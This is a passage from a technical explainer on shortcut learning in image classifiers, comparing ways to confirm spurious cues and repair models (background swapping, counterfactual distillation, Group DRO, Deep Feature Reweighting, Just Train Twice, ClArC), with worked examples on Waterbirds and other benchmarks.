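| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. The explanations made people less enthusiastic about it, but a median rating of 3 is closer to indecision than to finding a fault. In the wolf and husky experiment, the explanations led nearly all the students to mention the snow, but the snow was large and easy to see in the pictures.

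### What a wider search can add

Clustering and error grouping partly answer this objection because they do not depend on one person recognising a fault in one map. The aeroplane padding is direct evidence, since clustering found this cue when people had missed it in the same kind of map. The ImageNet search adds support on a larger scale, because its reviewers had no list of suspected cues and judged each component from several images together. The case for error grouping is weaker because there is disagreement over whether the groups are coherent.

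In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues by showing that explanations can contain information people don't see. For each cue, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on explanations from models left out of its training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

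On one of the two datasets, the second classifier, using saliency maps, was right 100% of the time when the cue was a small square, 99.6% when it was a stripe and 98.7% when it was noise over the whole image. It did almost as well on cue-free images from unaffected classes, whose maps showed nothing obvious to a person. On the other dataset, its overall accuracy was between 72% and 83%.

This shows that the information exists, but not that a developer could use it to find an unknown cue. Cardozo and colleagues trained the second classifier on models with the same cue it later had to detect, so they already knew the cue. They also used only toy images.

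Cues without a clear location are still the hardest to find. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that divides images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. It separated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur. For blur, colour casts or scanner signatures, checking the dataset's records and training simple models on reduced images may be more useful than looking at maps.

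### Confirming a cue

A cue remains a hypothesis, however it was found, until editing the image changes the prediction. The horse tag is a good model for this test because the researchers both removed it from horses and added it to a car. A simple measure is the percentage of images that switch class when the cue is added. If adding a tag changes the prediction to "horse" for 170 out of 200 pictures of other animals, the score is 85%. Pasting a blank patch of the same size in the same place shows how many would have switched without the tag. For scenery, comparing same-class with other-class background swaps serves the same purpose.

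If the prediction doesn't change, the model may not be using the cue even though it is in the dataset, as with the neural network that didn't use the horse tag. The model may also have a second cue that is sufficient on its own, so it is worth removing the first cue and its likely substitutes together before ruling the first one out.

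## Repairing the training images

If a test confirms that a model depends on a cue, the developer can change the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then retrain the model. The table compares four ways of doing this. A *counterfactual image* is a copy of an image with only one feature changed.

| Repair | What it needs | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images that break the link | Access to the rare combinations | Time in the field or clinic | New images bring cues of their own |
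| Cropping or masking | A box or mask for every image, in training and in use | A second model that has to run in use | Cues in the object's own pixels remain, and useful context is lost |
| Swapping backgrounds | Masks for the training images | A few hours of labelling, or computing time | The same cues remain, and the composites look unnatural |
| Generating counterfactual images | A good image generator and someone who can recognise the true class | Computing time and expert time | The generator makes poor edits, or there are too many classes |

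### Collecting images that break the link

The simplest repair is to photograph cows on beaches. The new pictures are real, and nobody has to draw masks or run a generator. Selvaraju and colleagues did something similar when they added female doctors and male nurses to their training set.

Balancing Waterbirds by adding images alone would take 3,314 more pictures of landbirds on water and 1,001 more of waterbirds on land, which would nearly double the training set. Full balance raised worst-group accuracy considerably in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. Smaller additions are also worth making, but a large network can memorise a handful of exceptions, so ten pictures of different cows on different beaches are better than ten of the same cow.

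Adding images from new sites helps more than adding images from existing ones. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) used a linear model to show why in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. Each site has its own traits, such as soil, light and camera. With only a few sites, some of these traits will correlate with the label by chance, and more images from the same sites repeat the coincidence. In their analysis, a model generalises poorly if there are fewer training sites than traits that vary between sites.

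Roder and Schweighofer point out that some combinations are too rare or too difficult to photograph. New pictures can also add a cue if they cover only some of the classes, as happened when Ferentinos extended PlantVillage with field photographs.

### Cropping and masking

Cropping each picture to a box around the object removes most of the scenery, and masking removes all of it, but the classifier then needs images treated the same way in use. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on grey backgrounds, for example, did much worse on ordinary images. The system therefore has to find the object in every new photograph before classifying it. This extra step adds running costs and can itself fail, so Roder and Schweighofer decided against the approach.

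Masks can also introduce a cue. If a colour-based mask cuts brown lesions out of diseased leaves, the shape of the cut reveals the disease. When the object is small or blurred, masking also removes context that might have identified it.

### Altering the background only in training

Another option is to vary the backgrounds during training and give the classifier whole photographs in use. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, made two kinds of altered copy. One keeps the object, replaces the background with noise or shuffled pixels, and keeps the label. The other removes the object and fills the hole, and the training penalises the model for still giving the original class:

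loss = loss on the original + loss on the copy with a new background − log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the original class after the object is removed. If the model still gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for an empty lake, the last term is 2.3, compared with only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1.

On Waterbirds, the two kinds of copy together raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 89.6% and lowered it on matching ones from 98.4% to 94.8%. Some drop is expected when a model stops using a helpful background. The penalty may add to the drop because, with only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird". The model therefore learns to link empty lakes with landbirds.

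The choice of fill greatly affected accuracy. When Chang and colleagues used only the copies without the bird, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was 85.6% with a learned fill but 71.7% with shuffled pixels, which is worse than standard training. They also tried penalising the influence of background pixels directly. The strongest penalty they reported produced the saliency maps most focused on the bird, but accuracy on mismatched backgrounds was only 72.4%. A saliency map that is more focused on the bird is therefore poor evidence that a repair has worked.

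The gains were smaller on real photographs from wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. The best combination of altered copies raised the area under the curve at new sites from 70.2% to 72.3%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. The method also needs a box or mask for every training image.

### Automated Background Swapping

Roder and Schweighofer reduced the labelling to a small part of the training set. On Waterbirds, their method has five steps:

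1. An annotator divides each of 287 training images, about 6% of the set, into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the cells that contain part of the bird. This took one person just over four hours, or a little under a minute per image.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these labels to estimate how likely each cell of an image is to contain part of a bird. It then processes the whole training set.
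3. The program turns these estimates into two masks per image. A strict mask cuts out the bird with as little scenery as possible. A generous mask removes the bird from the scene, so that no part of it stays behind.
4. An existing image generator fills the hole to make a complete, empty background.
5. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each bird, pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, and keeps the bird's label.

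For each bird, the program picks one of the two classes, landbird or waterbird, at random and takes a background from any image of that class. Since most landbirds appeared on land and most waterbirds on water, each bird has about an even chance of getting a land or water background, and nobody has to label the backgrounds.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs. For the last two columns, the researchers removed all 240 minority images from the training set. Last-layer retraining, described earlier, fits a new last layer on balanced data.

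| Method | Worst group, with minority images | All test images | Worst group, without minority images | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

When minority images were available, swapping scored only 2.3 points higher than last-layer retraining. Without them, swapping's score fell by less than a point, while the score for last-layer retraining fell sharply. The pattern was similar with a vision transformer. Without minority images, swapping reached 89.8% accuracy in the worst group and Chang and colleagues' method reached 45.5%, although the researchers had not retuned the settings for the new architecture.

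Two features of the experiment probably make the method look better than it would in practice. The Waterbirds test images are birds pasted onto scenes, so they resemble the training composites more than ordinary photographs would. The researchers also chose the settings for all the methods with minority images available, then kept those settings for the test without such images. A developer who has no minority images could not choose settings this way.

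### Why reweighting needs minority images

Reweighting methods make the minority images count for more in training, so they don't work if the training set has none. In the two-cue classifier from earlier, only the condition set by the minority images drove the background weight to zero. Giving those images more weight can speed this up, but no weighting of the other images can impose the same condition.

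Swapping backgrounds between training images creates the missing combinations of bird and background. The majority groups alone contain 1,057 waterbirds and 3,498 land backgrounds, enough for about 3.7 million pictures of a waterbird on land. Last-layer retraining could balance only landbirds on land against waterbirds on water, and in that balanced set the background still predicted the label every time. Swapping adds information from the annotator, whose marks show which part of the picture can change without changing the label.

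### Results on other datasets

Roder and Schweighofer also tested the method on two computer-generated datasets. Spawrious has four dog breeds in six settings, and Spurious Vehicles has four vehicle types in four settings. In both, the pairings of class and setting change between training and testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Test | Standard training | Chang and colleagues | Background swapping |
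|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one main setting per breed, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Dogs, one main setting per breed, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, one main setting per breed, hard | 71.7% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Dogs, two settings per breed, easy | 81.1% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Dogs, two settings per breed, medium | 50.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Dogs, two settings per breed, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
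| Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

The two mask-based methods did about equally well, so the labelling each requires is a better basis for choosing between them. Chang and colleagues' method used a detailed mask for every training image, while swapping used 400 coarse masks for the dogs. With exact masks, swapping reached 90.1% on the vehicles, so detector errors probably lowered its score by a few points. On some of the dog tests, a large pretrained model beat both methods without extra training (see "Using a large pretrained model instead").

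### Where the labelling effort should go

Annotators should mark doubtful cells as part of the object. In further tests on Waterbirds, marking every cell that contained even one pixel of bird did little harm. Marking only the cells that the bird filled completely sharply lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because pieces of bird then stayed in the backgrounds. Grids of 8 × 8 or coarser also did substantially worse. The fill mattered much less, since replacing the generator with the average colour of the background lowered accuracy by only about two points.

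For common objects, existing models can label which pixels belong to the object. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) gave a segmentation model each ImageNet picture with its class name and got up to three candidate masks. Six trained classifiers then scored the masks, which rated higher if the classifiers recognised the cut-out object and no longer found the class in the background. The process took just under 30 hours on one multi-processor machine, about twice as long as training a mid-sized vision transformer once.

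This scoring is risky if the classifiers share the shortcut. If they mistake a feeder for a hummingbird, they will give a higher score to a mask that includes the feeder with the bird, and every new background will then contain the feeder as well as the bird.

The method raised that transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to 75.5% with basic augmentation, but accuracy stayed at 81.9% with the strongest augmentation. Gains were larger on tests with a distribution shift, up to 19 points. The method also varies the object's size and position, so the new backgrounds may not account for all of the improvement.

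### Keeping useful context

Swapping backgrounds at random teaches a model to ignore all context, including habitat that helps identify an animal. Gao and colleagues instead took photographs from 243 wildlife cameras and pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species, so an elephant could be placed in another savanna but not in a Guatemalan forest. A model trained this way scored 36.5% on images from cameras left out of training, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method.

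This rule would not help with Waterbirds if the minority images were missing, because a waterbird would only be moved to another stretch of water. The developer has to decide whether the link between animal and habitat will hold where the model will be used.

Restricting the backgrounds also avoids some implausible composites. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method does not account for perspective or plausibility, and warn that this could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses. Pasted edges also look different from those in real photographs, so Nauen and colleagues blur them slightly and can mix untouched originals into the training.

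### Artefacts that cover the whole image

Swapping backgrounds cannot remove a colour cast, blur or scanner signature, because the cut-out object carries it onto every new background. A developer who knows what the artefact is may be able to vary it directly. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides in slightly different colours, and a classifier can learn to use the colour as a cue for cancer. Gao and colleagues randomly shifted the stain colours of their training images and reached 90.5% accuracy on slides from new hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best earlier method. The change has to be specific to the artefact, because broader distortions can alter the shapes of the cells and destroy evidence of the tumour.

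### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a repair for cues that nobody has identified or that lie inside the object. It starts with a trained classifier and works as follows:

1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a training image that causes the classifier to switch to another class.
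2. An expert compares the two pictures and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. After many such pictures, the classifier trains again, and the process can be repeated.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the example of a smile classifier trained on pictures in which the watermark tended to be bolder when the person was smiling. The generator strengthens the watermark on an unsmiling face, and the classifier switches to "smiling". The expert sees that the expression hasn't changed, so the picture is added to the training set as "not smiling", where it is a minority image because it has a bold watermark and no smile.

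The original version also added pictures whose true class had changed, labeled with the new class. Later versions discard these pictures because, as Delzer and Bender explain, they usually belong to groups that are already large, so adding them would make the imbalance worse.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, applied the method to size, a cue that no mask could remove. Their classifier had to tell early follicles from growing ones in images of rat ovaries. The layers of cells around the egg define the stage, but growing follicles are usually bigger, and the classifier had learned to use that difference. The repair raised accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of stage and size, from 65.9% to 83.9%. In other experiments, the method still worked when the training set had no minority images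 at all, for the same reason that swapping does. The section "Judging whether a repair has worked" compares the method with competing methods.

In most of these experiments, the "expert" was a second classifier trained on data without the spurious link, which a developer with a real problem wouldn't have. On simple pictures of squares, a human expert also improved the model, while random answers reduced its accuracy to chance. The method also needs a good generator. On tissue slides, the best one raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

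Knowing when to stop repairing the images is difficult because the validation images usually contain the same cue as the training images. Bender and colleagues therefore track the share of generated changes that the expert accepts as real changes of class. This share should rise as the model relies less on shortcuts.

Editing the images now takes much less computing time. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.02 images per second for a leading older generator, or 14 hours for 1,000 images. Their replacement makes each edit in one step by moving the image's internal representation along a direction meant to stand for a single concept. It produced 47.8 images per second for the squares and 0.35 for tissue slides, at which rate 1,000 slide images take about 48 minutes.

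The new generator also saves expert time, because the expert can judge each direction once instead of every picture. For the squares, the repair removed about 80% of the error either way. For a classifier of hair colour, it removed 21% of the error when each direction was judged once and 33% when every picture was judged. The directions for hair colour were less cleanly separated, so one verdict could be wrong for many of the pictures it covered.

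Edits to varied photographs are still unreliable. In a test on freight and passenger cars from ImageNet, the method showed that the classifier was using rail tracks, but many of the edits changed the whole scene instead of just adding rails. Average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, but this is weak evidence of a repair because the original classifier had made only two errors on the 45 test pictures with tracks.

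Having many classes is also an obstacle, because each edit moves an image from one class towards only one other. PlantVillage has 38 classes, so each leaf image could be edited towards 37 others, and Delzer and Bender warn that the number of images to generate could quickly become unmanageable.

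## Repairing the training objective or the last layer

A developer can also leave the images as they are and either change the training loss or refit part of a trained network. These methods differ most in how much the developer has to know about the groups in the data, such as which pictures show a waterbird on land or which X-rays carry a hospital tag.

### Group labels for every training image

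In standard training, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set hardly affect the average loss. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

objective = the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss in group g)

Sagawa and colleagues developed a practical training algorithm for this objective. It gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it multiplies each weight by exp(rate × the group's loss), then divides the results by their total to keep the sum at 1. The table shows one step with invented losses and a rate of 1.

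| Group | Old weight | Loss | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The network then takes an ordinary gradient step, with each image's loss multiplied by its group's weight. An older algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of standard training.

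The new objective achieves little if the network can memorise the training set. Once every training image has a loss near zero, the largest group loss is also near zero, leaving almost nothing to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by making the penalty on large weights up to ten thousand times stronger than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

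| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Strong regularisation hurts standard training but helps Group DRO because it prevents the network from fitting every training image, and the objective determines which images it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, standard training correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

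The model still generalises less well on small groups than on large ones. In that Group DRO model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a setting. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

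A simpler option is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally throughout training. On Waterbirds, this gave 88.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, after a wide search over settings for both. Equal weights don't guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit. On a text task, fixed weights did slightly worse than standard training.

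The main drawback of Group DRO is that someone has to label the background of all 4,795 training images, and must already know that the background is the problem.

### Group labels for a small set

*Deep Feature Reweighting*, the full name of the last-layer retraining method already mentioned, relies on the object features that often survive in a network with a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues carry it out as follows:

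1. Train the network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Take a smaller set of images with group labels. Keep every image from the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others.
3. Run these images through the network and save the features that reach the last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the saved features by logistic regression.
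5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, the researchers trained each new layer on about 500 images, with 2,048 features per image. With so few images, an unrestricted fit can pick up coincidences, so they added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. When they instead retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

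The smallest group limits the method because it sets the size of all the others. A balanced selection from the Waterbirds training set has only 4 × 56 = 224 images. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, which imitate medical projects with little data, the smallest group had eight images for training and two for validation, so a balanced set would have 32 images if drawn from the training data and eight if drawn from the validation data. Averaging over ten selections uses more majority images, but the minority images are the same every time. Extra classes or cues divide the data further. PlantVillage's 38 classes and two kinds of background would produce 76 groups to fill.

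Refitting also works better on balanced images that the network has not seen before. On CelebA, refitting on held-out images gave 88.3% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 80.7% for images from the original training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority group out of the first stage and used it only for the refit, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%. A likely explanation is that the network memorises individual minority images during training, which makes their features easy to classify, so the new layer learns little about handling unfamiliar ones. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) keeps the two stages separate by using one part of the training data to learn features and another to fit the classifier.

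Refitting the last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. Without ImageNet pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues' method reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it reached 85.0% on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. Useful features can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

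A developer with masks can avoid the need for group labels by refitting the last layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with the nine-class ImageNet composites used earlier to measure background dependence. The refit improved accuracy on new composites, on objects against black, and on objects pasted onto paintings. Mixing in ordinary images preserved most of the accuracy on unaltered photographs. Once the features are saved, a refit takes minutes even with more than a million images, so it is worth trying before retraining the whole network.

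### No group labels in training

If nobody has labelled the groups, a developer can look for minority images among the mistakes of a deliberately limited first model. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a standard model for a limited number of passes and collected the training images it still got wrong, which they called the error set. They then trained a second model with more weight on that set:

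loss = λ × (sum of losses in the error set) + (sum of losses on all other images)

If λ is 20, for example, each image in the error set counts 20 times. Liu and colleagues used the known Waterbirds groups to check what the error set contained. The table combines their results with the group sizes given earlier.

| Group | Share of training images | Approximate share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 1% |
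| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% |

The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the training set. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

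Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how many of the errors should be minority images. Let ρ be the share of training images in which the cue matches the class, and ε the share on which the first model does not follow the cue. Then

minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority images make up 72% of the error set. If ε rises to 0.05, their share falls to 50%, close to the 46% that Liu and colleagues found. The first model's mistakes therefore have to come from relying on the background. A model that often recognises the bird makes fewer mistakes on minority images, so ordinary difficult pictures make up more of its error set. Mislabelled pictures also end up in the error set, and giving them extra weight teaches the second model wrong labels.

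The method therefore depends heavily on the length of the first training run. On Waterbirds, it worked well when this run lasted 40 to 60 passes and less well outside that range. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the first stage fails if the model overfits. A model that has memorised the training set makes no mistakes on it, so the error set is empty.

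An earlier method, Learning from Failure, trains the two models side by side. The loss for the first model is designed to make it concentrate on images it already finds easy, which strengthens its shortcut. The second model gives each image the weight

weight = first model's loss / (first model's loss + second model's loss)

Suppose the first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.77. For an easy image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, the weight is only 0.09. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, this method did worse than Just Train Twice on all four datasets, possibly in part because it recomputes the weights during training. When they updated the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 passes instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.6% to 77.1%.

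### Inferring the groups

Other methods try to infer the groups, usually so that a method like Group DRO can use them. Garg and colleagues describe several. GEORGE clusters the features of a standard model, and ExMap clusters its saliency maps. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for confident mistakes each makes on the other's half. EIIL tries to split the data so that the relation between features and label differs as much as possible between the parts. If the inferred groups are wrong, the method that uses them protects the wrong images.

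Garg and colleagues' own method keeps the inferred groups as part of the classifier. After the first round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" branch for images the model classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it misclassified. The next round trains a separate output for each branch, and the process can repeat. In use, the classifier reports the class of the highest-scoring branch, so an image that scores highest on "hard waterbird" gets the label "waterbird". On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch received 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. A match with a hard branch also shows the user that the image resembles those the first model misclassified. But if the minority images are easy to learn, they never reach the hard branches.

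Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use the first model's uncertainty as well as its mistakes. Their model outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more, and its uncertainty about an image is

u = number of classes / (total evidence + number of classes)

With two classes, the uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.2 when the total evidence is 8. When Ye and colleagues retrain the classifier on a separate set of images, they give a weight of 1 to images the first model got right and a weight of u to those it got wrong, so an uncertain mistake counts for more than a confident one. They describe this as giving extra weight to mistakes, but u can't exceed 1, so the formula alone never makes a mistake count for more than a correct answer.

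### Group labels return when choosing settings

Methods that train without group labels often need them to choose settings such as λ, the strength of the weight penalty, and the length of training. Liu and colleagues chose these settings once by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels and once by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test images. The third method repeatedly trains on the fraction of images that currently has the highest loss.

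| Method | Waterbirds, settings chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Training on the highest losses | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Without group labels for validation, every method did worse than standard training with them, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. This is probably because choosing settings by average accuracy usually leads to weaker regularisation and longer training, which make memorisation easier.

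The labelled set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with only 119 labelled images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should use them to fit the model as well as to choose its settings. That is a good reason to try Deep Feature Reweighting first, provided every group has enough images.

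Garg and colleagues do without group labels for validation by sorting the validation images into the groups their model has inferred and using the lowest group accuracy. The validation set must still contain minority images, which are unusually common in the Waterbirds validation set because it is balanced.

### Penalising attention to a known artefact

A developer who knows what the artefact is can target it directly. *Right for the Right Reasons*, a method from 2017, adds a penalty when pixels that should be irrelevant influence the answer:

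loss = usual loss + λ × (influence of the pixels marked irrelevant)

A penalty in the training objective can discourage a classifier from relying on marked regions of an image. An attribution method, of the kind that produces saliency maps, measures how much those regions influence the prediction. If a hospital tag always appears in the top left corner, someone can mark that corner once for the whole collection. If the cue's position varies, every image needs its own mask. Like masking, the penalty can't deal with a colour cast, which covers the whole image. It may not work well even for backgrounds, as Chang and colleagues found with a similar penalty.

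### Removing the artefact's direction

The *Class Artifact Compensation* methods, or ClArC, look for the artefact in the network's features instead of in the pixels, so they can also deal with a colour cast. Delzer and Bender explain the main versions. Let *a* be the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for an image, and let *q* be 1 if the image has the artefact and 0 if it doesn't. The direction of the artefact is

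v = covariance of a and q / variance of q

For an artefact that is either present or absent, this is the average of the features of images with the artefact minus the average for images without it. All the images should come from one class. Otherwise, if most of the images with a ruler show melanomas and most of those without one show moles, the difference also reflects the disease.

*Projective ClArC* scales v to length 1 and inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

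new a = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here v·a is the amount of the artefact in an image's features, and z is the average feature vector of images without the artefact. The formula replaces each image's amount with the average amount in these clean images. Suppose a layer has only two features, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and v·z = 1. An image with features (5, 5) has v·a = 7, so the formula subtracts 6 × v and leaves (1.4, 0.2).

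The main risk is losing evidence about the disease. In the example, cutting the first feature from 5 to 1.4 does this if that feature also helps to measure the shape of a lesion. The method works best when the artefact's direction is at right angles to the directions that carry the real evidence, which is less likely in a small dataset. It also changes every image in every class, even though a feature that is an artefact for one class may be valid evidence for another.

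When only one class contains the artefact, the network may need no further training. If the developer retrains it, the layers before the projection must stay fixed, because otherwise they can learn to represent the artefact in a new direction. *Augmentative ClArC* uses the same formula but takes z from images with the artefact, so every image appears to have it. The developer then has to retrain the later layers, because the original network would assign nearly every image to the class that usually has the artefact.

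*Right Reason ClArC* leaves the features alone and penalises the network for responding to the artefact:

loss = usual loss + λ × (∇[m·f(a)] · v)²

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from the features, m gives each class a weight, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to a. The expression in brackets is therefore the rate at which the weighted scores change as the features move in the direction v. Setting a class's weight in m to zero switches the correction off for that class, which isn't possible with the projection. Delzer and Bender report that the developers of this version found it better than the other two in most cases.

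All three versions depend on an accurate direction, v. Estimating it requires at least one class with examples both with and without the artefact, and artefact labels for a representative part of the data. Clustering saliency maps can supply the labels, but any clustering errors carry over into v.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, combine a similar penalty with a worst-group loss. They average the features of each group and compare the averages. Differences between backgrounds within a class give the spurious direction, and differences between classes on the same background give the useful direction. Training penalises the last layer for aligning with the spurious direction and rewards it for aligning with the useful direction. The method needs a group label for every training image. They report 91.2% worst-group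 accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for Group DRO. But Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with Group DRO alone, so the comparison is weak evidence that the penalty adds much.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or camera sites. It aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If rulers predict cancer strongly at one clinic and weakly at another, the best weight for the ruler feature differs between them, so the method should discard that feature. The method does not discourage using rulers if they predict cancer equally well at every clinic.

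The main objection is that these methods often do no better than standard training. Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks in which standard training sometimes matched or beat the leading repair methods, although their remark is about the whole field, not invariant risk minimisation specifically.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the developer needs | When to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
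| Group DRO, with or without Park and colleagues' penalty | A group label for every training image, and labelled validation images | A group is empty, or so small that the network memorises it despite regularisation |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | A small labelled set with every group, preferably held out from training | The smallest group has only a handful of images, or the network lacks good object features |
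| Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure | No group labels in training, but some for choosing settings | There are no minority images, many labels are wrong, or the first model does not follow the cue |
| Garg and colleagues' inferred groups | No group labels, but minority images in both training and validation | Minority images are absent, or as easy to learn as the others |
| Right for the Right Reasons | A mask of the irrelevant pixels | The artefact covers the object or the whole image |
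| Projective ClArC | Artefact labels for some images, and a class that appears both with and without the artefact | The artefact shares its direction with real evidence, or is valid evidence for another class |
| Right Reason ClArC | The same labels, and further training | The labels are too few or too unreliable to give an accurate direction |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Images labelled by environment | The cue is equally reliable in every environment |

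## Using a large pretrained model instead

Instead of repairing a classifier, a developer could skip training and use a model already trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, which probably include some cows on beaches. Such a model can't pick up the shortcuts of a small dataset it wasn't trained on, but it can learn others from the pictures and captions on the web. Tests up to 2026 show that backgrounds still mislead these models.

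### Classifying from a written description

*Zero-shot* classification means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of the task. The best-known model for this is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Other groups have since trained many open versions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another that does the same for text. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

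To make a classifier, the developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". The model then chooses the class whose description best matches the image:

answer = the class c with the largest cos(image vector, text vector of c)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

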